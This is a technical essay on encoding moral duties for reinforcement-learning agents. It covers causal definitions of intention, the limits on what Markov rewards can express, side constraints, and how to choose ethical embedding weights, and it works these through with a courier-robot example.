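Ward and colleagues treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, so their definition applies to MDPs. On the crowded pavement, the robot intends the near misses because, if they were going to happen and make people jump aside however it drove, it could drive gently and arrive just as soon. On the narrow pavement, it does not intend them, since guaranteeing them would give it no reason to drive differently. The definition therefore distinguishes the two versions of route A. Applying it requires comparing policies in altered worlds, so it is better suited to auditing a finished policy than to adding a constraint to a linear program.

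They also define intention purely in terms of behaviour, so that an observer can infer it from how an agent adapts when the environment changes. The two definitions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning it still chooses the best policy after such changes. Many trained systems are not robustly optimal. *Model-free* reinforcement learners, for example, learn which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict the actions' effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such a learner can still have intentions, and that the necessary means to its intended ends also count as intended. But the learner cannot work out what those means are, so someone else has to do the causal analysis.

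*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) allows for imperfect agents by measuring how close a policy comes to the best policy for reaching a given set of states. This helps when training stopped early or the model differs slightly from the real environment. But on its own, the measure could lead us to mistake side effects for aims. If the courier can only take route A, B or C, and a delivery involves at most one violation, route A is the best policy for committing violations. The robot would then appear to intend them even on the narrow pavement. Checking the policy against a version of the world in which violations don't help would avoid this mistake.

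*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to the design of an algorithm, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The test therefore concerns the intentions of the people who built the machine rather than the machine's own.

### The problem of closeness

Causal definitions still depend on how the modeller describes the harm. In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the side track curves back to the main track, so a diverted trolley will kill the five unless it hits the man on the side track and stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this case in two ways. With separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the bystander who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. With a single variable for both, the bystander intends to kill him.

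Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*. Philippa Foot, in her 1967 essay on abortion and double effect, imagined explorers trapped in a cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They use dynamite on him and explain that they wanted only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. If this excuse worked, the doctrine would forbid very little, because few plans require the victim's death. Even the footbridge plan would be permitted, since the man would stop the trolley even if he survived.

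Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is a weak safeguard for an engineered system, because an engineer who wanted a plan to pass could keep splitting variables until it passed.

Warren Quinn gave a better reply in a 1989 article on the doctrine. He argued that it takes special justification to further one's purpose by deliberately involving people in something that harms them, whether or not the harm itself is useful. The explorers need the man's body to be where the explosion is, and the bystander in the loop case needs the man to be in the trolley's way, so neither can use the excuse.

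Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test fits this reply quite well. It removes the man from the model, so splitting his death from the collision makes no difference. In Lindner and colleagues' framework, an engineer could get a similar result by giving a negative utility to being pushed onto the track as well as to dying there, but would have to do this for every way a plan might use someone.

### Does intention affect what is permissible?

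T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), doubts the doctrine's claim that permissibility depends on intention. In his view, whether an act is permissible generally depends on the reasons for and against it, while the agent's intentions matter mainly to how others should judge the agent. For example, if the military gain from bombing a weapons factory justifies the expected civilian deaths, the pilot's hatred of the civilians doesn't make the raid impermissible.

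The example of the two cars supports Scanlon. If the car that likes killing dogs may not hit the dog, its only other option is to hit the human. Hitting the dog is surely the right choice for both cars, and the car that likes killing dogs is at fault for what it would do in other situations. Lindner and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this objection, because two cars with the same plan and the same goal always get the same verdict.

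One reply, which Scanlon partly accepts, is that intentions help predict what an agent will do next. This matters to an engineer who approves a policy before a machine runs it thousands of times. If pedestrians on the crowded pavement stopped jumping aside, a courier that relied on scaring them would have a reason to drive even closer, while the courier on the narrow pavement would not. So an engineer can agree with Scanlon that the second car should hit the dog and still refuse to allow that car on the road.

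## Deciding whether a duty can be written as a reward

Some duties cannot be written as a *Markov reward*, whatever numbers the designer picks. Markov rewards are the usual kind, and they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything that happened earlier. This limit is a possible explanation for the seven experts' failures at editing a reward, besides the obvious one that they picked the wrong numbers.

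Whether a duty can be written as a Markov reward depends on what the reward has to achieve:

- *Make one permitted policy optimal.* This is enough if the engineer would be happy with any acceptable behaviour.
- *Make exactly the permitted policies optimal.* The reward then expresses the duty itself, and the choice among permitted policies can depend on something else, such as the task reward.
- *Rank all policies correctly.* This matters if a learner stops before it finds an optimal policy, because the reward then has to favour the better of two imperfect ones.

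An engineer can easily make one permitted policy optimal if the policy doesn't randomise or change over time, by giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version of the problem "rather trivial". It is also not very useful, because the engineer must already know the policy to write the reward.

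A duty is harder to write as a reward when the best permitted policy is randomised. When the courier's violation limit is an average of 0.3 per delivery, the best policy takes routes A and B half the time each. A reward that makes this mixture optimal must make A and B equally good. Subtracting 5 for each violation does this, since both routes are then worth 7.5. However, taking A every time is also optimal under this reward, and it averages 0.5 violations. A learner might therefore settle on either the permitted mixture or a policy that breaks the limit.

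### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and Littman, who argued in 2016 for a single ethical utility, later helped to show what a single reward cannot express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- a partial ordering of policies, such as some great, some good and some to avoid;
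- a partial ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

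They also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for each *neighbour*, meaning an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Search for rewards that give every acceptable policy the same value and every neighbour a value lower by at least some margin $\epsilon$.

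If a margin above zero is possible, the algorithm returns the reward. The search is a linear program that takes the occupancies as known and solves for the rewards, the reverse of the constrained planner's program.

Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be made optimal through a series of improvements that each change the action in one state. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour before it reaches an acceptable one. If every neighbour is worse than the acceptable policies, so is every other unacceptable policy.

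The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes the list of acceptable policies. A rule that allows two actions in each of 100 states permits $2^{100}$ policies, or more than $10^{30}$, so the designer could not write out the list.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets they sampled had no suitable reward, so the impossible cases aren't just contrived exceptions. The share of sets without a reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. It fell when the acceptable policies only had to beat the unacceptable ones and could differ in value among themselves. But real duties are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a moral requirement has no reward.

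### Treating two patients alike

Suppose a medical robot examines two patients, one after the other. Each examination can be full ($f$) or quick ($q$), and the first choice doesn't affect the second patient's condition or the options available. The robot's duty is to treat the patients alike. It may give both a full examination, or both a quick one if time is short, so both policies should be optimal.

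Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for examining the first and second patient. The values of the two alike policies sum to

$$V(ff) + V(qq) = \big[r_1(f) + \gamma r_2(f)\big] + \big[r_1(q) + \gamma r_2(q)\big].$$

The values of the two unlike policies sum to

$$V(fq) + V(qf) = \big[r_1(f) + \gamma r_2(q)\big] + \big[r_1(q) + \gamma r_2(f)\big].$$

Both sums contain the same four terms, so they are equal. If $ff$ and $qq$ are both optimal, each has the highest achievable value $V^*$, so the unlike policies' values also sum to $2V^*$. Neither can exceed $V^*$, so both equal it. Any Markov reward that makes both alike policies optimal therefore makes the unlike policies optimal too.

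Even if the alike policies differ in value, they cannot both be better than both unlike policies when the two sums are equal. A reward could make $ff$ the only optimal policy, but that would express a duty to examine everyone fully.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must choose each action exactly once. They show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help either.

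A linear constraint on occupancies has the same weakness. If $ff$ and $qq$ both satisfy it, so does the average of their occupancies. A robot that tosses a separate coin for each patient has exactly this average, and it treats the patients differently half the time. The proof is therefore no reason to prefer the constrained planner's linear program to a reward.

Both methods work if the state records the first choice. The state "examining the second patient" becomes two states, one following a full examination of the first patient and one following a quick examination. The engineer can then give a reward of 1 if the second examination matches the first and 0 otherwise. The two policies that treat the patients alike are each worth $\gamma$, and the other two are worth 0. The proof no longer applies because the reward for the second examination now depends on the first, so the terms in the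 two sums differ. A constrained planner can use the same record to forbid a quick examination after a full one, or a full examination after a quick one.

Some duties need much more memory than others. To treat any number of patients alike, the robot only has to remember which examination the first one had. But if a duty depended on the full record of 20 patients, the state would have to distinguish $2^{20}$ records, about a million. Someone also has to know, before the robot starts, which facts it will need to remember.

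### Limits, risk and lost options

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy. They prove that Markov rewards cannot do this for most tasks of three types.

The first type has several objectives, such as delivering parcels and avoiding violations. A single reward can produce the right ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes rankings that put one objective strictly before another or maximise one objective subject to a limit on another.

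In the courier example, no reward can reproduce the ranking set by a limit of 0.1 violations on average. The limit permits route C but not route A, so C should rank above A. A policy that takes A one time in five and C otherwise averages exactly 0.1 violations, so it is also permitted. Its task value is 6 and C's is 5, so it should rank above C. But under any reward, the value of this mixture lies between the values of A and C. If C ranks above A, it must also rank above the mixture.

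The result may matter little in practice. With a penalty of 20 per violation, route A is worth 0, B is worth 6 and C is worth 5, which ranks the individual routes correctly. An engineer who never wanted the robot to randomise between them would lose nothing. The result is also compatible with ethical embedding, which needs only the optimal policies to be right, though how large the penalty must be is a separate question.

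The second type involves attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a curved function to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the curved total across all possible trajectories, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. In that case, the only order-preserving changes a Markov reward can make to the total are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

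Attitudes to risk matter for duties because harm may be worse when it is concentrated. Suppose an operator thinks ten near misses on one delivery are worse than one near miss on each of ten deliveries, and wants the penalty for a delivery to be the square of its number of near misses. The first near miss then adds 1 to the penalty, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. A Markov reward can't assign these penalties unless the state includes the number of near misses so far on that delivery. If it does, the engineer can set the penalty for near miss number $n$ to $2n-1$ (ignoring discounting).

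Skalse and Abate call the third type *modal* because it concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A courier might have a similar duty never to enter a street that it could leave only by breaking a rule. An engineer who knows the town can find those streets and penalize entering each one. But another town would need different penalties, and Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment.

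Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Both results matter more for a learner than for a planner, which already has a model of the town. They also matter when a robot trains in simulation. Skalse and Abate point out that a simulator may underestimate risks, so telling a robot to avoid states from which it could quickly get into danger can be safer than telling it to avoid only the dangerous states.

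### When a reward is enough

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies when this is true. It shows that a Markov reward can represent preferences over *histories* (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries between histories if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

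| Condition | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | values that can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into X and Y doesn't change which is better | a limit on average violations |
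| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | an absolute prohibition |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor | treating two patients alike |

The fixed factor in the last row is the discount for that event. It can differ between events but can't be negative, so multiplying a difference by it can never reverse that difference. The two patients break this condition because a full examination of the second patient is better after a full examination of the first but worse after a quick one.

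If preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it depends on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. More memory can therefore fix a failure of the fifth condition, as it did for the patients and for the squared penalty, but it can't fix a failure of any of the other four.

A limit on average violations breaks two of those four axioms. At a limit of 0.1, the courier's operator prefers route C to route A, but prefers a one-in-five chance of A (with C otherwise) to C for certain, which breaks independence. Continuity requires some mixture of B and A to be exactly as good as C. No mixture is, because B alone is better than C, and adding even a tiny chance of A takes the average over the limit and makes the mixture worse than C. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both failures with another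 example.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" concludes that constrained MDPs do not always fit its notion of "goals and purposes", though one could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow. Still, when a limit on average risk breaks the independence axiom, that looks like a fault in the limit. Such a limit can lead an operator to choose a coin toss between a risky route A and a safer route B, even though, if the coin selects A, the operator would rather the robot took a third route, C. An absolute prohibition avoids this problem. A planner that first minimises the probability of a forbidden act, and then maximises task value, breaks only the continuity axiom. Continuity requires that some small enough chance of the forbidden act be worth taking for a benefit, which an absolutist deliberately rejects.

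Completeness is also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that all the values involved can be compared. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable. An engineer who agrees with those philosophers could still write a reward for a robot that has to act, but the reward would compare values the engineer considers incomparable.

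### Duties that arise from breaking other duties

Some duties apply only after an agent has failed to fulfill another. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it ought to place an order. Logicians call the second duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*.

A simple penalty scheme can miss duties that apply only when another duty is broken. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) trains an agent by giving it a fixed penalty whenever a theorem prover finds that its action breaks a norm. Suppose the agent ought to do $a$, and ought to do $b$ if it doesn't do $a$, but could also do $c$. It can take only one action at a time, so the duty to do $a$ rules out both $b$ and $c$. The agent gets the same penalty for either, so it has no incentive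 to choose $b$ over $c$. Neufeld acknowledges the problem and suggests grading the penalties. A penalty of 1 for $b$ and 2 for $c$ would be an ordinary Markov reward, so the problem is the fixed penalty rather than Markov rewards in general.

The agent needs memory when the original failure leaves no trace. An empty cabinet stays empty until someone fills it, but a near miss on the pavement is over in a second. If the courier ought to report every near miss, its state has to record whether any remain unreported.

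The engineer should also penalise failing to report instead of rewarding reports. If a near miss loses the robot 1 point and a report earns it 2, the robot gains 1 point each time it nearly hits someone and then reports it. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also minimises penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance, and its case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations.

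Whether an agent should be penalised when norms conflict can also depend on the past. In Neufeld's example, a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty. But if an agent's own earlier actions caused the conflict, a designer may want to penalise the agent whatever it does next. A reward can treat these cases differently only if the state records how the conflict arose.

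A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after another duty has been broken. A well-behaved robot may never reach the states where this happens, so its actions there don't affect the value of its policy from the start state. Abel and colleagues compare policies by that value, and therefore count a preference about unreached states as one that no reward can express. However, a planner that solves the Bellman equation for every state still finds a best action in states the robot isn't expected to visit. This is an advantage of using a reward over the constrained planner's linear program, which doesn't constrain actions in those states. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a direct test, which forces the agent to break the first duty and then checks whether it meets the second.

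### Side constraints and sums of penalties

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways a moral theory can take rights seriously. It can aim to minimise the total number of rights violations, or it can treat rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimising violations. In an example from Pomona College course notes on Nozick, a sheriff can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people. The sheriff should do so if the goal is to minimise violations, but a side constraint forbids it.

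A constraint can apply in the same way to a person's own future conduct. The University of Virginia lecture slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) state that people should respect a constraint even if doing so means they will violate it many times later.

A sum of penalties cannot express a duty that forbids a violation now even when it would prevent more violations later. Suppose a courier robot has a developing fault in its proximity sensor and nowhere safe to stop. If it pushes through a crowd to reach the workshop, it will pass too close to one person now. If it goes round the crowd, the fault will make it pass too close to five people later. With a penalty of $P$ for each violation and no discounting, the total penalty is $P$ for pushing through and $5P$ for going round. Pushing through therefore scores better for any positive $P$, and raising $P$ increases the difference.

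Discounting can change the answer, but for a morally irrelevant reason. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, going round becomes better if all five violations are at least 16 steps away. With $\gamma$ below 0.5, one violation now would outweigh a violation at every later step. But at $\gamma = 0.4$, a parcel due in ten steps would count for only about a ten-thousandth of its value, so the robot would have almost no reason to deliver it.

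Some moral tests on policies don't match Nozick's view either. A limit of one expected violation per run permits pushing through the crowd and forbids going round it. The forbidden-state test rejects both options, which leaves the robot without a policy. A governor that checks only the next action comes closest, because it blocks pushing through the crowd and allows turning away. Svegliato and colleagues criticise governors as myopic, but a strict side constraint is also meant to consider only the next action.

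For the courier with the faulty sensor, the sum seems to give the better answer. A person who refuses to do wrong now can usually refuse later too, but the robot can't avoid the later near misses, and its operator is responsible for all of them. The side constraint is more convincing when the act is graver or uses someone as a means, as in the sheriff's case. Constraints may also come in degrees. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick's argument for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". If a constraint holds only up to some level of harm, an engineer has to choose that level.

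### Recasting a duty as something to maximise

Consequentialists can reply that an outcome can include who did what, and when. Philosophers call this reply *consequentialising*. From the sheriff's point of view, a world in which the sheriff kills an innocent person could then be worse than one in which rioters kill ten. A sheriff who brings about the best outcome under that ranking will refuse to carry out the execution, as Nozick requires. With enough freedom in ranking outcomes, it seems that any moral theory can be restated as a requirement to maximise something.

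Any moral test on policies can be written as a reward in a weak sense. We can give a score of 1 to every policy that passes and 0 to every policy that fails, then maximise the score. But standard planners and learners need a reward they can add up step by step, and this score doesn't provide one.

The recast theory may also need a different ranking at each moment. For the courier to respect a strict side constraint, a violation now must count as worse than five later ones, and at each later moment, a violation must count as worse than any that would follow it. A planner, however, normally uses one fixed reward for the whole run. The engineer could give a reward of 1 for each action of the policy that goes round the crowd, but would first have to use the constraint to find that policy.

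Bowling and colleagues' history-based reward is more general, but a planner may need to remember the whole run to calculate it. It also cannot express a limit on average violations, because such a limit does not meet the conditions that even a history-based reward requires.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identify a further problem. The logic they use defines an agent's obligations as whatever holds when it acts optimally, so every duty corresponds in principle to some implicit reward. But if that reward has to score whole histories, someone must decide which histories deserve high scores, which requires the precise statement of the duty that the reward was supposed to replace.

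Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly is easy to write, but it leaves out the robot's other duties. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas write duties like these as logical formulas and use the reward only for the robot's tasks. The robot then looks for the best policy that satisfies the formulas. This approach gives up some of the guarantees of ordinary planning. Without random exploration, the algorithm is guaranteed only to find a policy that can't be improved by switching to another permitted action in a single state, and a better policy may exist.

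## Setting moral rewards so that a learner puts ethics first

A Markov reward can penalise a near miss, because it happens in a single step, but not the breach of a duty that depends on the agent's history. The designer of a learning courier robot still has to decide how large to make the penalty. If it is too small, the robot will take route A and accept the penalties. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to calculate a penalty large enough that the robot earns the most reward only by putting ethics first.

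The method has two steps. *Reward specification* turns a moral value, such as civility, into a moral reward. *Ethical embedding* then merges that reward with the task reward, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the combined reward.

### Turning a moral value into a reward

In the 2022 version of their scheme, a moral value has two parts:

- a set of *norms*, each of which prohibits, permits or requires an action;
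- an *evaluation*, which scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in favour of it).

The norms and the evaluation have to agree, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and a required action can't have one. The evaluation is needed because some actions, such as giving to charity, are good without being required. Philosophers call these actions *supererogatory*, and a list of norms alone has no category for them.

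Each part then becomes a reward. The penalty part, $R_N$, is −1 for every norm that an action breaks. The praise part, $R_E$, is the action's score if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A bad but permitted action therefore receives no penalty, and every violation receives the same penalty, however serious it is.

An *ethical* policy earns the highest achievable total on each part. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most task reward of all the ethical policies. A policy can therefore be ethical without a perfect record. If the town closed route C, for example, route B would become the courier's ethical-optimal policy, whereas a constrained planner with a limit of zero would find no policy.

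The definition also makes supererogatory actions, which are praiseworthy but not required, compulsory in practice. Suppose that helping a lost pedestrian is such an action. An ethical-optimal courier must collect as much praise as it can before its deliveries count, so if there were always another lost pedestrian to help, it would never deliver the parcel. The group concedes that its definition may seem too restrictive, but defends it as necessary for a formal guarantee. Neufeld, however, keeps the guarantee and leaves good deeds optional by using the same kind of embedding with a single moral reward that covers only norm violations.

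Keeping penalties and praise separate doesn't by itself prevent an agent from piling up praise while it ignores some of the norms, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say it does. The merged reward adds the two parts, so one unit of praise cancels one violation. Suppose the courier can reach two lost pedestrians only by passing too close to a third. Helping them earns 2 − 1 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets for staying away. The guarantee depends on the assumption that some policy does best on both parts at once. No policy does in this case, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

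### Finding the smallest weight that works

The merged reward is

$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E),$$

where $R_0$ is the task reward and $w_e$ is the ethical weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if an MDP is finite and has at least one ethical policy, there is a weight at which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

The proof uses policies that always take the same action in the same state. A finite MDP has a finite number of these. Each unethical one earns less moral reward than an ethical policy does, so its total reward is lower once the moral reward has enough weight. Because the number of unethical policies is finite, a single weight can be large enough for all of them. The ethical policies all earn the same moral reward, so the one with the highest task reward is optimal.

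We can write the condition as a formula. For a given starting state, let $V^\pi$ be the task value of policy $\pi$, let $G^\pi$ be its expected total moral reward, and let $\pi^*$ be an ethical-optimal policy. The weight has to satisfy

$$w_e > \max_{\pi \text{ unethical}} \frac{V^{\pi} - V^{\pi^*}}{G^{\pi^*} - G^{\pi}}.$$

The top of the fraction is the task value that a policy gains by being unethical, and the bottom is the moral reward that it gives up. In the courier example, each violation has a moral reward of −1 and there is no praise, so $G$ is −0.5 for route A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C. Route C overtakes A at a weight of (10 − 5) / 0.5 = 10 and B at (8 − 5) / 0.1 = 30, so the weight has to be above 30.

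| Ethical weight | Route A | Route B | Route C | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7.6 | 5 | A |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 31 | −5.5 | 4.9 | 5 | C |

A real MDP has too many policies to compare one by one. The algorithm looks only at the *convex hull*, which here means the policies that are optimal for at least one weight. It has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull with *convex hull value iteration*. This works like ordinary value iteration, but for each state it stores a list of pairs (task value and moral total) instead of a single number, and it drops any pair that isn't the best for some weight. If the hull contains $n$ policies, this takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration.
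2. Find the two policies on the hull with the highest moral totals.
3. Calculate the weight at which the better of the two overtakes the other from every starting state, and choose a weight slightly above it.

Comparing two policies is enough because, as the weight rises, the optimal policy moves along the hull in order of moral total, so the policy with the second-best moral total is always the last to be overtaken. This holds only for policies on the hull. If the courier had an extra route worth 5.1, with 0.05 violations, that route would have the second-best moral total, but route C would overtake it at a weight of only 2. An engineer who chose that weight would get a robot that takes route A. The algorithm leaves the extra route out because it is not optimal at any weight, and so correctly compares C with B.

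The designer needs a model of the environment to run this algorithm, and has already found an ethical-optimal policy by the end of step 2. If the designer also controls the robot, installing that policy would be simpler than building a reward that teaches it to the robot. The method makes more sense when someone else trains the robot. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, presents it as a way to design environments rather than agents. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, point out that third parties may use such an environment with unknown learning algorithms and priorities. If they receive only the merged reward, they can't reduce the weight of the ethical part.

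The theorem doesn't cover violations a robot commits while learning, or a robot that stops learning slightly too soon. At a weight of 31, route C is only 0.1 better than route B, so a learner with small errors in its estimates could easily settle on B.

### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world called the Public Civility Game. Two agents head to separate destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a wastebasket. The other agent follows a fixed route, but has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step.

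The left agent's task reward is 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Its moral reward is 10 for putting the garbage in a wastebasket and −10 for pushing it onto the other agent. The discount factor is 0.7. The hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task value | Moral total | Weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: pushes the garbage away regardless | 4.67 | −5 | 0 to 0.52 |
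| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: always uses a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The boundary between the last two is (1.43 − 0.59) / (2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71 and trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent learned the ethical policy, and its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

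We can work out from the rewards that a task value of 4.67 means arriving in four moves and 0.59 means arriving in six. The regimented policy's values fit an agent that takes five moves in half of its runs and six in the other half, and uses the wastebasket only in the six-move runs. This policy never breaks the norm, but it counts as unethical because it doesn't earn all the praise available. A designer who cared only about the norm could have used any weight between 0.52 and 0.7.

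The experiment confirms the calculation, but it is an easy test because the environment is tiny and Q-learning is certain to find an optimal policy in a finite MDP if it explores for long enough. At a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy is worth only 0.012 more than the regimented one (2.294 compared with 2.282).

Rodríguez Soto also applied the method to a chatbot that carries out surveys inside a video game. The chatbot learned to question a simulated user respectfully while trying to collect as much information as possible.

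### Why no weight is safe everywhere

The weight of 0.7 is specific to this version of the game. In the 2022 version, the moral rewards are 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, and the weight has to be above 7. Changing the scale of the task reward also changes the required weight. If the courier's routes were worth 100, 80 and 50 instead of 10, 8 and 5, its weight would have to be above 300.

Rescaling is easy to correct for, but a change in the probability of a violation is more dangerous because the designer may not notice it. If route B averages 0.001 violations per delivery instead of 0.1, the weight has to exceed 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. A robot trained with the old weight of 31 would value route B at 7.969 and take it every time. The less likely a violation is, the larger the weight has to be to rule out the unethical option, so the designer has to recalculate it for each environment. An error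 in the model can have the same effect. If the designer believes that route B averages 0.1 violations but the true figure is 0.05, a weight of 31 is too small.

It is not obvious that the robot should avoid route B. A weight above 3,000 means giving up more than 3,000 units of task value to prevent one near miss. In a more extreme case, suppose route C has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, and staying in the depot has no risk and a task value of 0. The ethical-optimal policy puts ethics first however much task value is lost, so the robot stays in the depot. The theorem still holds, and any weight above 5 million produces this behaviour. Proving that a weight exists therefore doesn't show that the resulting behaviour is sensible.

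Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report that a large ethical weight can make it harder for agents to learn their own tasks, or even prevent it. A designer who chooses an enormous weight to avoid calculating the minimum therefore risks this problem, even though any weight above the minimum selects the same policies in theory. At a weight of 5 million, one accidental violation during training changes the robot's total by 5 million, while the difference between a fast and a slow safe route might be 1. The learner has to detect that difference among much larger fluctuations.

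A designer can also rank the rewards without using a weight. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms, with proofs of convergence, that keep the rewards separate. The learner maximises the first reward, then maximises the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. These algorithms suit a designer who controls how the agent learns, whereas embedding also works for someone who can only supply a reward. They would also keep the courier in the depot, because that result comes from the ranking rather than the weight.

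### Policies that no weight selects

Some reasonable policies are not optimal at any weight. Suppose the courier has a fourth route, D, with a task value of 8.5 and 0.3 violations per delivery. It is faster than B and safer than A. An engineer who allows an average of 0.3 violations, and doesn't want the robot to choose routes at random, should pick D.

No ethical weight will make the robot take route D. That route is worth $8.5 - 0.3w_e$, which is more than route B only if the weight is below 2.5, and more than route A only if the weight is above 7.5. As the weight rises, the robot switches directly from A to B.

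This is because D does worse than the even mixture of A and B, worth 9, that a constrained planner chooses at this limit. Whatever the weight, the mixture's score is the average of A's and B's and is higher than D's, so at least one of A and B must also score higher than D. On a graph of task value against violations, D lies below the straight line from A to B, and so inside the hull. If the engineer rules out randomisation, the constrained planner chooses D, but a robot that maximises the weighted reward still won't.

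This limit doesn't affect ethical embedding, because the policies with the highest moral total are always at the edge of the hull. A designer can therefore rely on weighting to put ethics first without exception, but less so to reach a particular compromise.

### Several agents, larger problems and several values

In 2023 the group extended the embedding to several agents that learn at the same time, which is harder because the best policy for one agent can depend on what the others do. The extension applies to environments where the moral objective can be fully met even if only some of the agents act, as when one passer-by rescues someone from a pond. The group proves that in these environments a suitable weight makes ethical behaviour the best choice for each agent whatever the others do, so each agent can learn independently.

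In the example game, agents of unequal ability gather apples to survive. They can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. The moral value is beneficence, so a norm might forbid an agent with plenty of apples from taking donations. With the calculated weight, the agents learned when to donate and when to take, and all of them survived.

Computing a hull becomes impossible in large environments. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replace it with two approximations:

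- A deep reinforcement learning algorithm, which ranks the moral reward above the task reward, learns a *reference policy* for the whole group of agents.
- A binary search looks for the smallest weight at which the merged reward favours that reference policy. For the courier, a search between 0 and 64 would try 32, at which route C wins, then 16, at which B wins, then 24, and so close in on 30.

This version also allows for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In experiments on a version of the apple game too large for the exact method, agents learned to behave beneficently. But the method has not been proven to work. The learning algorithm may not find the best reference policy, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that a large enough weight exists.

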